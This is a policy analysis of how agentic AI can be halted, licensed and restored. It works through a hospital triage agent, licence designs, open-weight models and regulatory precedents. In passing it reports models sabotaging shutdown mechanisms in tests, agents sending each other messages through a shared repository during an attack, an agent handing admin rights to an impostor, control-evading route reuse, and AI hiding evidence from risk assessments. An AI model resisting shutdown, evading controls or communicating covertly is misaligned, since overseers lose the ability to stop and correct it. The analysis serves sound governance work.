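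Much of the legal share depends on one coding rule. The rule required the models to classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in the law, because victims had no takedown duty to rely on and no remedy that worked across borders. Such harm could equally count as a gap in technology, since nobody can reliably screen this content in advance. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. That assumption is extreme, because a platform can delete a reported deepfake without new technology, but the 80% figure still depends too heavily on this rule to be used as a general fact about AI.

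Even when nobody had the legal authority to force a stop, the operator could usually have turned off its own product. The models often labeled such a stop differently, some as "available but not used" and others as "possible but absent". Under both labels, the operator could have stopped the system and kept it running.

### Six places to halt an agent

Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a chatbot because the agent has more parts. The language model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions, using accounts and passwords it has been given. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt the combined system.

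| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent |
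| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover who buys chips, not what runs on them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Earlier effects remain, and the logs may be damaged |

In the hospital case, suppose the model developer stops answering the triage agent's requests. The program on the cloud company's server keeps running, and patients stay in the order it last gave them. If the cloud company shuts down the server instead, the software firm may have a backup that starts automatically. To stop the system cleanly, the hospital, the software firm, the cloud company and the model developer must act in a sensible order, and no law in force sets that order. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used another site, a shared software repository, to pass messages to one another.

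No law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. The bill would not apply to the cloud company in the hospital case.

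Perez would require whoever controls a site to keep a working way to halt activity there. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud companies and model-hosting services to interrupt a specified activity. Each order would expire unless the agency showed that the order was still necessary. Some researchers would build the control into chips that stop working without renewed permission.

### When the off-switch no longer works

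An agent may also evade attempts to stop it. Perez cites experiments, covering more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The researchers had designed those situations to provoke resistance. In a test built from realistic scenarios, the rate was about 16%. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop, including one in which a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer.

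An agent that is too obedient can also be dangerous. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. An off-switch therefore has to verify the user's identity and be somewhere the agent cannot alter.

Han and Boyle describe how a restriction can fail without any resistance. In their delivery network, a supervisor closes a region by withholding routes into it. Over time, some agents save old routes for reuse and others learn to repair broken connections. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, the control operates as designed, but vehicles enter the closed region anyway because the network no longer depends on the supervisor for routes.

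They propose a test for whether an intervention J is still useful:

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u,

where Risk(J) is the worst-case chance of the forbidden effect, ε is the highest chance anyone will accept, and u is the least service the system must go on providing. The supervisor keeps control only as long as at least one authorised intervention passes both parts. Switching everything off satisfies any limit on risk but fails any service requirement above zero.

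By this test, a hospital that no longer has enough triage nurses lacks control of the agent even if the off-switch works, because switching the agent off would fail the second part. The power to stop the agent therefore depends as much on keeping the nurses, or a working older version of the agent, as on the switch. Han and Boyle have not yet tried the approach on real systems, and calculating a worst-case risk for a hospital full of software that adapts would be very difficult.

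### Knowledge, authority and means in different hands

In the hospital case, the nurses are likely to notice the problem first, the health regulator has the legal authority to stop the system, and the software firm and the model developer control most of the technical means of doing so. Perez calls this mismatch the central problem with stopping agentic AI.

Other industries divide knowledge in similar ways. Airlines don't build their aircraft, but they have their own engineers and flight data, so they can challenge the manufacturer. They must also report certain faults, and independent investigators examine accidents. A hospital has no comparable way to check an AI model.

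A single authority with power over all six sites would still have to reach each company, put the steps in order and confirm that the agent had stopped. Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. When the Conficker worm spread from 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

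Even someone with the knowledge, authority and means to act may not do so. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, even though they have the instruments and controls they need. The 340 incidents in which someone could have stopped the system but didn't suggest that people overseeing AI have the same problem. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A hospital could have the agent suspend itself when its error rate passes a set level, unless a named doctor decides otherwise.

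### Who decides that the danger is serious enough

Most powers in AI law to stop a system apply only when a specified condition is met, and often the regulated company judges whether it has been met. By Perez's count, only Korea's emergency shutdown power and Vietnam's transitional power let a public body act on its own judgment of a risk.

Besides the conflict of interest this creates, the company's own evidence may become less reliable. Anthropic acknowledges in its scaling policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that they might be able to hide evidence. It responds by demanding "very high evidentiary standards". Perez considers this a poor response, and he is right that a higher standard of proof is little help if the system being judged can tamper with the evidence.

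Some dangers also build up without any single event to trigger a stop. An AI office assistant may exceed its task through a series of steps that each look reasonable. In one study, a simple monitor caught about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps before they occurred. A pattern in the logs can therefore serve as a trigger, provided that someone outside the company can see the logs.

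Perez suggests three changes to European law that would give deployers' evidence more weight. Deployers would see how the provider tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the AI Act now requires them to tell the provider first. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The hospital group could then get an investigation without first proving why the agent ranks older patients too low.

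Another approach is to base triggers on what a system has permission to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research argue that models' abilities and tendencies are too poorly understood to rely on when managing loss of control. They concentrate on where people use a system, what resources it can reach and what it may do with them. A regulator does not have to accept the developer's opinion of the model's capabilities to check whether the triage agent can order tests. They also rank failures partly by how hard the resulting harm is to interrupt. That difficulty is a good reason to act on weaker evidence when stopping the system later would achieve little.

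### When anyone can copy the model

All of this assumes that somebody controls the model. A developer can monitor a model it hosts, update its safeguards, revoke a customer's access or discontinue it. The developer loses each of these powers over any copy that someone downloads, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. Whoever has the copy can remove its safeguards, connect it to tools and pass it on without the developer knowing. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

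A withdrawal order can therefore make a developer take down its own copy and stop offering the model, but it cannot recall copies others hold. If the hospitals' software firm ran the triage agent on an open-weight model, the model's developer could publish a corrected version and hope the firm installed it. The hospitals could still switch off their own agent. They could also keep using the model if its developer retired it for commercial reasons, which makes open weights attractive to anyone who wants deployers to hold lasting rights.

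In late 2026, the best open-weight models were a few months behind the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Willison noted that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points at launch, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. In July, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

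A government that withdraws a closed model because of its hacking abilities may gain about half a year before a similar model is free to download. That is long enough to repair many systems, but a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

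### What a government can still reach

The most effective point of control is the decision to publish. Because nobody can undo publication, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends considering staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches what happens. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should publish a model only if it meets testable safety criteria. Either rule would bind only developers the government can regulate, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

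Hosting is the next point of control. Large models need expensive servers, which many users rent, and a government can order companies on its territory to stop running a model or offering it for download. None of the laws Perez surveyed is aimed at the websites that distribute models. An order to stop hosting a model would slow the spread of new copies but would not affect existing ones. It would also become less effective over time, since models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, as Epoch AI found in 2025.

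Governments can also control large-scale use by hospitals, banks and their own departments, wherever the model comes from. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the United States had not banned these models outright but was restricting them through measures such as procurement bans. To enforce such restrictions, a government must know who uses which models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. To enforce an order against a model and its variants, a regulator would also need to trace altered copies to the original model, and researchers are developing ways to do this.

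Finally, a government can make later versions harder to build. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, including data centres in other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American developers are also trying to stop Chinese competitors from training on their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combined pressure as severe. But this pressure affects only future models, so Kimi K3.1 Pro will run as well as before.

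A closed model hosted abroad can be switched off, but the company able to do so may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The regulator can order local deployers to stop using the model or try to block access to it, as China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow for foreign services. Courts disagree about whether an order should apply worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a global order requiring Google to remove search results, while the EU's highest court declined to require global removal in a privacy case.

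### Which positions gain and lose

The analysis of the six sites most strongly supports developers' claim to decision rights, because nobody can stop a hosted model quickly without the company that runs it. This is a good reason to require developers to carry out a stop, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone, because operators in the incident study often could have stopped a system and did not. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its claim to control the model afterwards.

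The incident study supports giving a public authority the power to compel a stop, although less strongly than its headline figure suggests. For agents and physical harm, a licensing law that granted only this power would achieve little. The regulator would also have to check before deployment that somebody can detect the danger and halt the system. Open weights strengthen the case for requiring approval before release instead of relying on emergency orders afterwards.

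The executive has the best tools for dealing with chips and foreign companies. However, open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, so its orders against closed models mostly delay the danger, and it has to use that time to strengthen defences. Outside evaluators could correct the bias that arises when companies judge for themselves whether a trigger has been met, but they control none of the six sites.

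Sector regulators are better able to stop a dangerous system than their small place in the debate suggests. A health regulator may know little about how a model works, but it can forbid hospitals to use the model for triage, whether the weights are open or closed and wherever the developer is based. That power doesn't stop a criminal from running the same model on a private server.

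## How a licence could record the rights

In the hospital case, a public licence could combine the knowledge, legal authority and technical means that different parties hold. Before the agent ran, the health regulator would set out who may make each decision, on what evidence and how quickly. The companies would have to accept those terms to sell the agent. Perez found little in current law to use as a model.

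### What a licence attaches to

A regulator can license a firm, a model, an application, a deployment, or the computers that the system runs on. In the hospital case, the application is the triage product that the software firm sells to any hospital, and the deployment is its use in these six emergency departments. The choice of what to license largely determines what happens to the regulator's powers when someone updates or sells the system.

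| What the licence attaches to | After an update | After a sale |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | The licence covers the new version automatically | It stays with the firm if new owners buy the shares; a buyer of the model alone needs its own |
| The model | A large enough change makes a new model, which needs a new licence | It can follow the model if the buyer qualifies |
| An application | It continues unless the change alters what the product does | It can pass to the product's buyer, with consent |
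| A deployment | It continues while the change stays within the approved scope | A new supplier or hospital owner needs consent |
| Computing capacity | Nothing changes | The data centre's buyer takes over the duties |

These are the likely defaults, and a statute could change any of them.

A deployment licence fits the triage agent most closely, because the agent's safety depends partly on how many nurses the hospitals have kept. But the regulator would have to review every hospital group that buys the product. An application licence needs only one review, which can't account for local staffing. The regulator could combine the two by reviewing the product once and having each hospital group file a short declaration about its staff and fallback arrangements.

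*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes three stages that a government could license for frontier models: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Microsoft might need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Alternatively, a developer could obtain a single licence before starting and keep it by meeting conditions at every stage, or need only a deployment licence with conditions on how it trained the model.

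With separate licences, the regulator can end a model's release without affecting the data centre or the next training run. A single licence is simpler, but the regulator will hesitate to revoke it if that is the only sanction. A deployment licence, even a retrospective one, doesn't cover models that a developer never releases. Smith adds that a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before any deployment licence applied.

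### A three-tier example

ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on AI, proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a training licence for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Cloud companies and data centres with capacity above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence. Firms building products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

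The compute tier would cover many sites too small to train a frontier model alone. A data centre at the 10^17 limit would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, at full speed to complete one training run at the 10^25 limit. The tier would therefore probably cover the cloud company in the hospital case, while the AI Kill Switch Act would not. However, ControlAI would require compute licensees only to track their hardware and check who their customers are. To make the licence useful in an emergency, the regulator would have to add a duty to halt a named customer's program when ordered.

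ControlAI's application tier would do little for the hospital's patients. An agent that ranks older people too low has no new capability, so it would probably receive automatic approval, as would the update that caused the fault. ControlAI designed the scheme for catastrophic risks, and a regulator that wanted to protect patients would need to test accuracy as well as capability.

ControlAI would let an AI Safety Board order the shutdown of models and applications. The regulator could also take away licences and delete systems that break its prohibitions. The proposal does not assign anyone to decide whether a halted system can return.

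### Scope

The scope of a licence describes what its holder may run. *AI Deployment Authorisation* represents a deployment as S = (M, D, A, H, C, U), where M is the model, D is the data used to train and operate it, A is the set of actions it can take, H is the arrangement for human oversight, C is the set of technical controls, including shutdown, and U is the intended use. A permission applies to one deployment in one jurisdiction.

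For the triage agent, A would include ranking patients and ordering the first tests, H would be a nurse who can change the order, and U would be adult emergency triage in six named departments. If an update let the agent pass bookings to a second agent, A would change even though the model stayed the same, and the software firm would need permission, which a licence that named only the model would not require.

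Something in such a precise description changes almost every week, so the regulator needs a way to approve some changes before anyone makes them.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA already does this for medical devices that use AI. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which a manufacturer submits along with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things in a plan:

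1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The method it will use to develop, validate and implement them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

The manufacturer can then make the pre-authorised changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). Changes outside the plan may still need one, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA first drafted its approach for machine learning. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, reports that the final version covers AI more broadly but hardly alters which changes qualify or what a plan must contain.

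In Fama and Jensen's terms, the regulator ratifies a whole class of changes once, and the manufacturer initiates and implements each one. This suits changes the manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining the triage agent on another year of patient records. The plan's value depends on the tests it specifies. Suppose the approved agent misses 2% of heart attacks among patients over 65 and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 4%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 400 past heart attacks in that age group. A test on 400 patients of all ages with all complaints would include far too few heart attacks among patients over 65, so the faulty version in the hospital case could easily pass.

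A plan should also compare each version with the one the regulator originally approved. If the firm only has to show that each new version is no more than half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the agent five points worse without breaking the plan.

The harder problem in the hospital case is that, under the FDA's method, the manufacturer must describe its changes, and the software firm can't describe what the developer will do to the underlying model. The firm could instead promise to adopt a new version only after it passes fixed tests. But a new version might repair a serious security hole and fail the test for older patients. The plan could let the firm install that version at once, provided it stops using the agent for patients over 65 until someone corrects the ranking.

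### Permission that continues and can end

*AI Deployment Authorisation* provides the most detailed design for a permission that the authority can withdraw at any time. An assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with its intended purpose (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and the quality of its records (T). The authority approves it if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

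where τ is the pass mark for that use in that jurisdiction. (The letters A and C have different meanings here from those in the description of scope.) A triage agent that scored 95 on four of these and 60 on control would average 88 but still fail a pass mark of 80. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the pass mark, so a score of 84, give or take 6, would fail.

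Requiring every score to pass prevents a firm from making up for a bad off-switch with excellent record-keeping. But the design defines R as the likelihood and severity of harm, so the formula works only if a higher score means less harm. Otherwise, it would approve dangerous systems and reject safe ones. There is also no agreed test that would give an AI system 84 points for alignment.

The certificate would identify the deployment and its scope, any conditions, the version of the rules the assessor applied, an expiry date, and whether the certificate is still valid. It would also carry a digital fingerprint of the evidence, so that any later change to the file could be detected. The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate because of a serious incident, false or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, or a new pass mark. The last ground would let a regulator tighten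 its standards without waiting for a particular system to fail.

Revoking a certificate doesn't stop a program, so the hospital's systems would have to check the certificate before accepting the agent's rankings or test orders, and refuse them if it was no longer valid. The hospital controls those connections, so the check would work even if the software firm did nothing.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* would let insurers and infrastructure operators, as well as regulators, end a permission. Giving more parties this right makes it more likely that someone acts, but an insurer may end cover because of its own losses rather than any danger to patients. An insurer's decision is a poor reason to switch off the triage system in six emergency departments overnight, though it could reasonably trigger a review by the regulator within a day or two.

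### Who restores a halted system

Giving the right to restrict the agent and the right to restore it to different holders, as Han and Boyle suggest, protects patients from a company that is impatient to restart its product. The holder who restores the agent then has to rely on the records, and Han and Boyle distinguish control that works from control that the records can justify. If the software firm failed to log a change in what the agent may delegate, the hospital's off-switch might still work, but nobody could establish that from the logs. The licence should therefore require the firm to freeze the logs whenever anyone halts the agent.

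The restorer also has to decide what the agent may keep from before it was stopped. In Han and Boyle's delivery network, the software may reuse reliable knowledge of the roads after a region reopens, but not approvals it received before the closure. The triage agent could likewise keep what it has learned about each laboratory's speed, but a doctor would have to reissue any test orders that were waiting when the agent stopped. Han and Boyle would also let one component propose a repair, but require an independent process to approve it and check that the repaired system still allows the next intervention. If the system cannot be restored safely, they consider it proper to keep it restricted or remove it permanently.

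A separate restorer may be slow, since it gains nothing from the agent's return. The licence can set a deadline for a reasoned decision, but it must also specify what happens if the deadline passes. If the agent returns automatically, a faulty system could go back into use because the regulator was overworked. If it stays off, patients may suffer because of a backlog. A sensible default would be to let the agent resume for patients under 65 while the fault among older patients awaits a decision.

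### Who succeeds to a right

A licence can lose its force when the firm or its product is sold. If a larger company buys the software firm's shares, the legal holder of the licence stays the same, so the buyer could argue that it needs no new permission. If the company buys only the triage product, the licence may stay with a firm that no longer runs it. The regulator can deal with both cases by requiring its consent before control of the firm or the product changes. It can also make the buyer take over any restriction already in force, such as a ban on using the agent for patients over 65, which might otherwise lapse with the sale.

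A legal transfer does not ensure that the off-switch still works. Han and Boyle point to technical protocols that keep the right to intervene with the correct person when someone replaces, copies or rolls back an agent, as long as the agent's actions pass through a common checkpoint. They would add a "control handoff", in which the supervisor tests the replacement control, receives the right to use it, carries over existing restrictions, and retires the old control only when no gap remains. Before shutting down the old version, a buyer that moved the triage agent onto its own model would have to show that the physician's switch stops the new one.

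They also propose a "revocability record", which a regulator could attach to the licence. For each control, the record lists the effect the control blocks, the assumptions it depends on, the evidence for it, the service that must continue, and the events that require a new check. For the physician's switch, one assumption would be that the agent has no second route to the laboratory's booking system, so any new connection to that system would require another test.

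The licence also needs to provide for a successor to the regulator. Powers given to "the authority responsible for medical devices" are more likely to survive a reorganisation than powers given to a named agency, but this wording doesn't help if a government abolishes the function or stops funding it.

### Licences between companies

A statute can also set terms for the licences that developers grant to their customers. California did this to protect the hidden labels that identify AI-generated images, video and audio. Under the wording reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a developer had to require customers by contract to keep the system's ability to add these labels. If the developer knew that a customer had disabled labelling, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the customer then had to stop using the system.

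This duty to revoke, which Perez counts among existing stop powers, took effect on August 2, 2026, but California made revocation optional on September 30. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new process as one of notice, correction and reporting. Under the new law, SB 1000 (text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026), a developer that learns of a breach has 72 hours either to end the customer's right to use the system or to notify the customer. A notified customer has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, including any copies, and to report which it did. If the customer does neither or sends no report, the developer must tell the state's attorney general.

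A developer that chooses termination must now act a day sooner. If it chooses notice, the altered system can lawfully run for up to seven days after discovery, and the law sets no deadline for telling the attorney general. The state's power over customers also seems weaker. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) let public lawyers ask a court to order a customer to stop using a system after revocation. SB 1000 omits that provision and leaves a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The penalty accrues daily for developers, but the bill does not expressly apply daily accrual to their customers.

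The change also has advantages, because a customer can correct a mistake without losing the system, and the attorney general hears about customers who refuse to do so. If a similar rule covered safety features in medical software, the hospitals would much prefer a few days to correct a fault to a sudden termination by the model developer. But unlike a labelling fault, one that endangers patients needs an immediate restriction during those days.

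Under either version, the developer has to act only if it knows of the breach. SB 1000 also requires the customer to be identifiable. Because the law expressly imposes no duty to monitor customers, a developer that never checks for breaches will seldom have to act.

### What open-weight terms can do

This matters most for open weights, since developers usually don't know who is using them. Meta's Llama licences let the company end a user's rights for breaking the terms and require the user to delete the model. To enforce this, Meta would have to discover the breach, identify the user and probably sue. Developers who use the Apache 2.0 licence, a common choice for open models, cannot withdraw its copyright permission over unsafe use. That permission is irrevocable for users who keep to the licence's few conditions, none of which requires safe use.

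California's original rule suited such licences poorly because it required developers to revoke permissions they might have promised never to revoke. Under SB 1000, a developer can meet its duty by notifying the customer and, if necessary, the attorney general. The law also binds the customer directly, so the customer's duty no longer depends on the licence's terms.

From January 1, 2027, California's Assembly Bill 853 will also prohibit websites that offer model weights for download from knowingly making available a system that fails to place the required labels. The websites do not need to find the model's users to comply.

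### Chips that need renewed permission

Some researchers want to put the licence into the hardware, which could cover open-weight models running on large servers. A secure part of an AI chip would store the licensing authority's public key. The authority would use the matching private key to sign a short message that names the chip and allows it a certain amount of computation. The chip would check the signature, count its use, and slow down or stop when the allowance ran out. The authority could stop a chip by withholding the next message, without having to find the data centre or get its owner to cooperate.

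However, the chip can't detect whether it is being used to rank patients or attack a network. Refusing permission would stop everything running on it, including the work of other customers who share the server. The millions of chips already in use lack the mechanism, and an owner with enough skill and time might be able to tamper with a new one. The private key would be a very valuable target, since a thief could use it to license any chip and a hostile government official could refuse to license a rival country's chips. Foreign buyers would have good reason to look for another supplier.

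Renewable permission is therefore better suited to limiting large-scale computing by an uncooperative owner than to correcting a hospital's software.

### Expiry compared with revocation

Any licence can be set to expire unless someone renews it. Expiry helps because the regulator can end the permission without having to win an argument. How much it helps depends on how long revocation takes.

Suppose a licence lasts T days and someone finds a defect at a random moment during the term. On average, T/2 days remain until expiry, which is 45 days for a 90-day licence and 182.5 days for a 365-day licence. Waiting for expiry would therefore, on average, end the use sooner than revocation only if revocation took more than T/2 days.

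A regulator can start revocation and let the licence run out if that happens first. If revocation takes R days, and R is no longer than T, expiry comes first with probability R/T. When it does, it saves R/2 days on average, so the average benefit of expiry is R²/(2T) days per defect. The table uses revocation times of 21 days, roughly the 15 working days that the EU's AI Act normally gives a firm to correct a system, and 180 days, for a case in which the firm fights the decision.

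A lost form or a backlog at renewal could also cause a safe system to be switched off by mistake. The last row assumes that this happens at 2% of renewals and that each lapse lasts five days.

| Illustration, in days | 90-day licence | 365-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait until expiry | 45 | 182.5 |
| Faulty use avoided per defect, if revocation takes 21 days | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Faulty use avoided per defect, if revocation takes 180 days | 135 | 44 |
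| Safe use lost to wrongful lapses, per year | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If a serious defect appears once in ten years and revocation is fast, expiry adds little protection. A 90-day licence would avoid about 0.25 days of faulty use a year and lose 0.4 days of safe use, while a 365-day licence would avoid 0.06 and lose 0.1. A shorter term increases both amounts in the same proportion, so whatever the term, expiry would be worthwhile only if a day of faulty triage did at least 1.7 times as much harm as a day without the agent. That may well be true in an emergency department that still has enough nurses.

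When revocation is slow, expiry avoids more than thirty times as many days as it loses under either licence term. A regulator that expects long legal battles therefore has a strong reason to issue licences that expire. There is much less need for expiry if the regulator can suspend a system within hours.

The sum leaves out defects that nobody has noticed. Tests at renewal might find some of them, which favours shorter terms. The sum also assumes that the regulator refuses to renew a faulty system. A regulator with thousands of renewals may start to approve them automatically, and then expiry creates paperwork for firms without protecting anyone. Still, expiry helps when a new government neglects its AI law, because licences due for renewal lapse unless officials act, and the firms will complain loudly enough to make the neglect visible.

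### A licence for the triage agent

The following licence applies to the deployment in the six emergency departments. It lasts 365 days, with a 30-day grace period so that the agent does not have to stop suddenly because a form was lost. All the time limits are illustrative. The safety team works for the hospital group, and the licensing panel is part of the health regulator but takes no part in suspending systems.

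| Right | Holder | Trigger | Time limit | Who restores | Who succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Regulator; safety team | A request or an incident | Logs within 24 hours | Not applicable | The regulator's or hospital group's legal successor |
| Modify | Software firm | A planned change passes its tests | Seven days' notice, except for security fixes | Safety team can require the last approved version | The firm's buyer, with the regulator's consent |
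| Restrict | Safety team | Missed heart attacks exceed the agreed limit in any age group | Immediate effect; review within seven days | Licensing panel | The safety team of any merged group |
| Suspend in one department | Physician on duty | Reasonable suspicion of danger | Immediate effect; review within 24 hours | Safety team | The next physician on duty |
| Suspend in all six | Medical director; regulator | Evidence of a shared fault | Within one hour of the decision | Licensing panel | The director's deputy; the regulator's successor |
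| Withdraw | Regulator | False evidence, or a serious fault uncorrected after 60 days | 14 days' notice unless patients are in danger | Licensing panel, on a new application | The regulator's successor |
| Restore | Licensing panel; safety team for one-department halts | New tests meet the patients' agreed limits | Reasoned decision within ten days; 24 hours for one department | Not applicable | The panel's or safety team's successor |
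| Retire | Model developer, for the model; software firm, for the agent | The holder's own decision | 180 days' notice | Nobody; the hospitals validate a replacement | Any buyer, who takes over the notice period |
| Reassign | Regulator, with the hospital group's agreement | Sale, merger or insolvency | Decision before the transfer | The previous holder resumes if the transfer fails | The regulator's successor |

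Under this licence, the faulty model version would have to pass a test on 400 past heart attack cases among older patients. If it passed, a physician who noticed the low rankings could halt the agent in that department at once. By the next morning, the safety team could have restricted it to patients under 65 in all six departments, and the software firm could return to the last approved version. The licensing panel would have ten days to decide whether the agent was fit to treat patients of all ages again.

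The licence both permits and requires the physician on duty to act. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. If a hospital let all its staff stop the agent but made nobody responsible for doing so, they too could all fail to act.

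The most doubtful entry in the table is the 180 days' notice before the model developer retires a version. The health regulator licenses the deployment, and the model developer has not applied for a licence. The regulator could refuse a licence unless the software firm has a contract in which the developer promises to give that notice and to keep the last approved version available. A firm with thirty employees may not be able to get such a promise from a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The regulator would then have to either approve an agent whose model might be withdrawn at short notice or tell the hospitals to go without the agent.

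## What older licensing regimes show about lasting powers

The licence for the triage agent would protect patients only if the regulator's powers lasted for years and the regulator used them even when doing so was expensive and unpopular. Regulators of cars, aircraft, medicines, reactors and oil wells have often been in that position. Their records help to show whether a power stays in force through a new version of the product, a new owner and a new government, and whether its holder will use it despite the expense and opposition.

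| Case | Holder | Trigger | Halt or restriction | Who decided on the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A car dragged a pedestrian, and the DMV doubted Cruise's account | October 24, 2023 | DMV; the driverless cars never returned |
| Waymo on freeways | DMV | Cars kept entering closed roadworks | November 11, 2026 | DMV, with no timetable |
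| Tesla's automated steering | Federal road safety regulator | Crashes involving inattentive drivers | Recall in December 2023 | Nobody; the cars stayed in use |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Two fatal crashes in five months | March 13, 2019 | FAA, on November 18, 2020 |
| Makena, a medicine | FDA | A failed trial | April 6, 2023 | Nobody; the withdrawal was final |
| Davis-Besse reactor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Suspected cracks, then severe corrosion | February 16, 2002 | NRC, in March 2004 |
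| Deepwater oil drilling | Interior Department | The Deepwater Horizon explosion | May 28, 2010; reissued July 12 | Interior Secretary, on October 12, 2010 |

### Cruise and the all-or-nothing permit

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for licensing AI in use. In August 2023, Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews and freezing at junctions in San Francisco, and one collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. The DMV considered either step too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead. This left fewer cars that could hurt someone but did not change how they drove.

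On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another agency, while Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV had the authority to suspend the permits, but it relied on Cruise for the evidence.

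The suspension had no fixed length. Cruise could apply for its permits back once it met the DMV's requirements, and meanwhile it could test cars with a safety driver. It never regained permission to run without one, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024. General Motors had other reasons, including the cost, but the DMV had shown it would use a power that could ruin a licensee.

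### Graded restrictions and Waymo

On April 28, 2026, California gave its DMV more ways to restrict a company's operations. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, it can limit fleet size, hours, areas, road types or weather conditions, or require a safety driver. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but can act at once against an "imminent hazard". The company can submit data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied.

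The DMV used the new power on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, within seven months. Waymo had voluntarily stopped using freeways in May, after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. It was returning to them by late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not solved the problem, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

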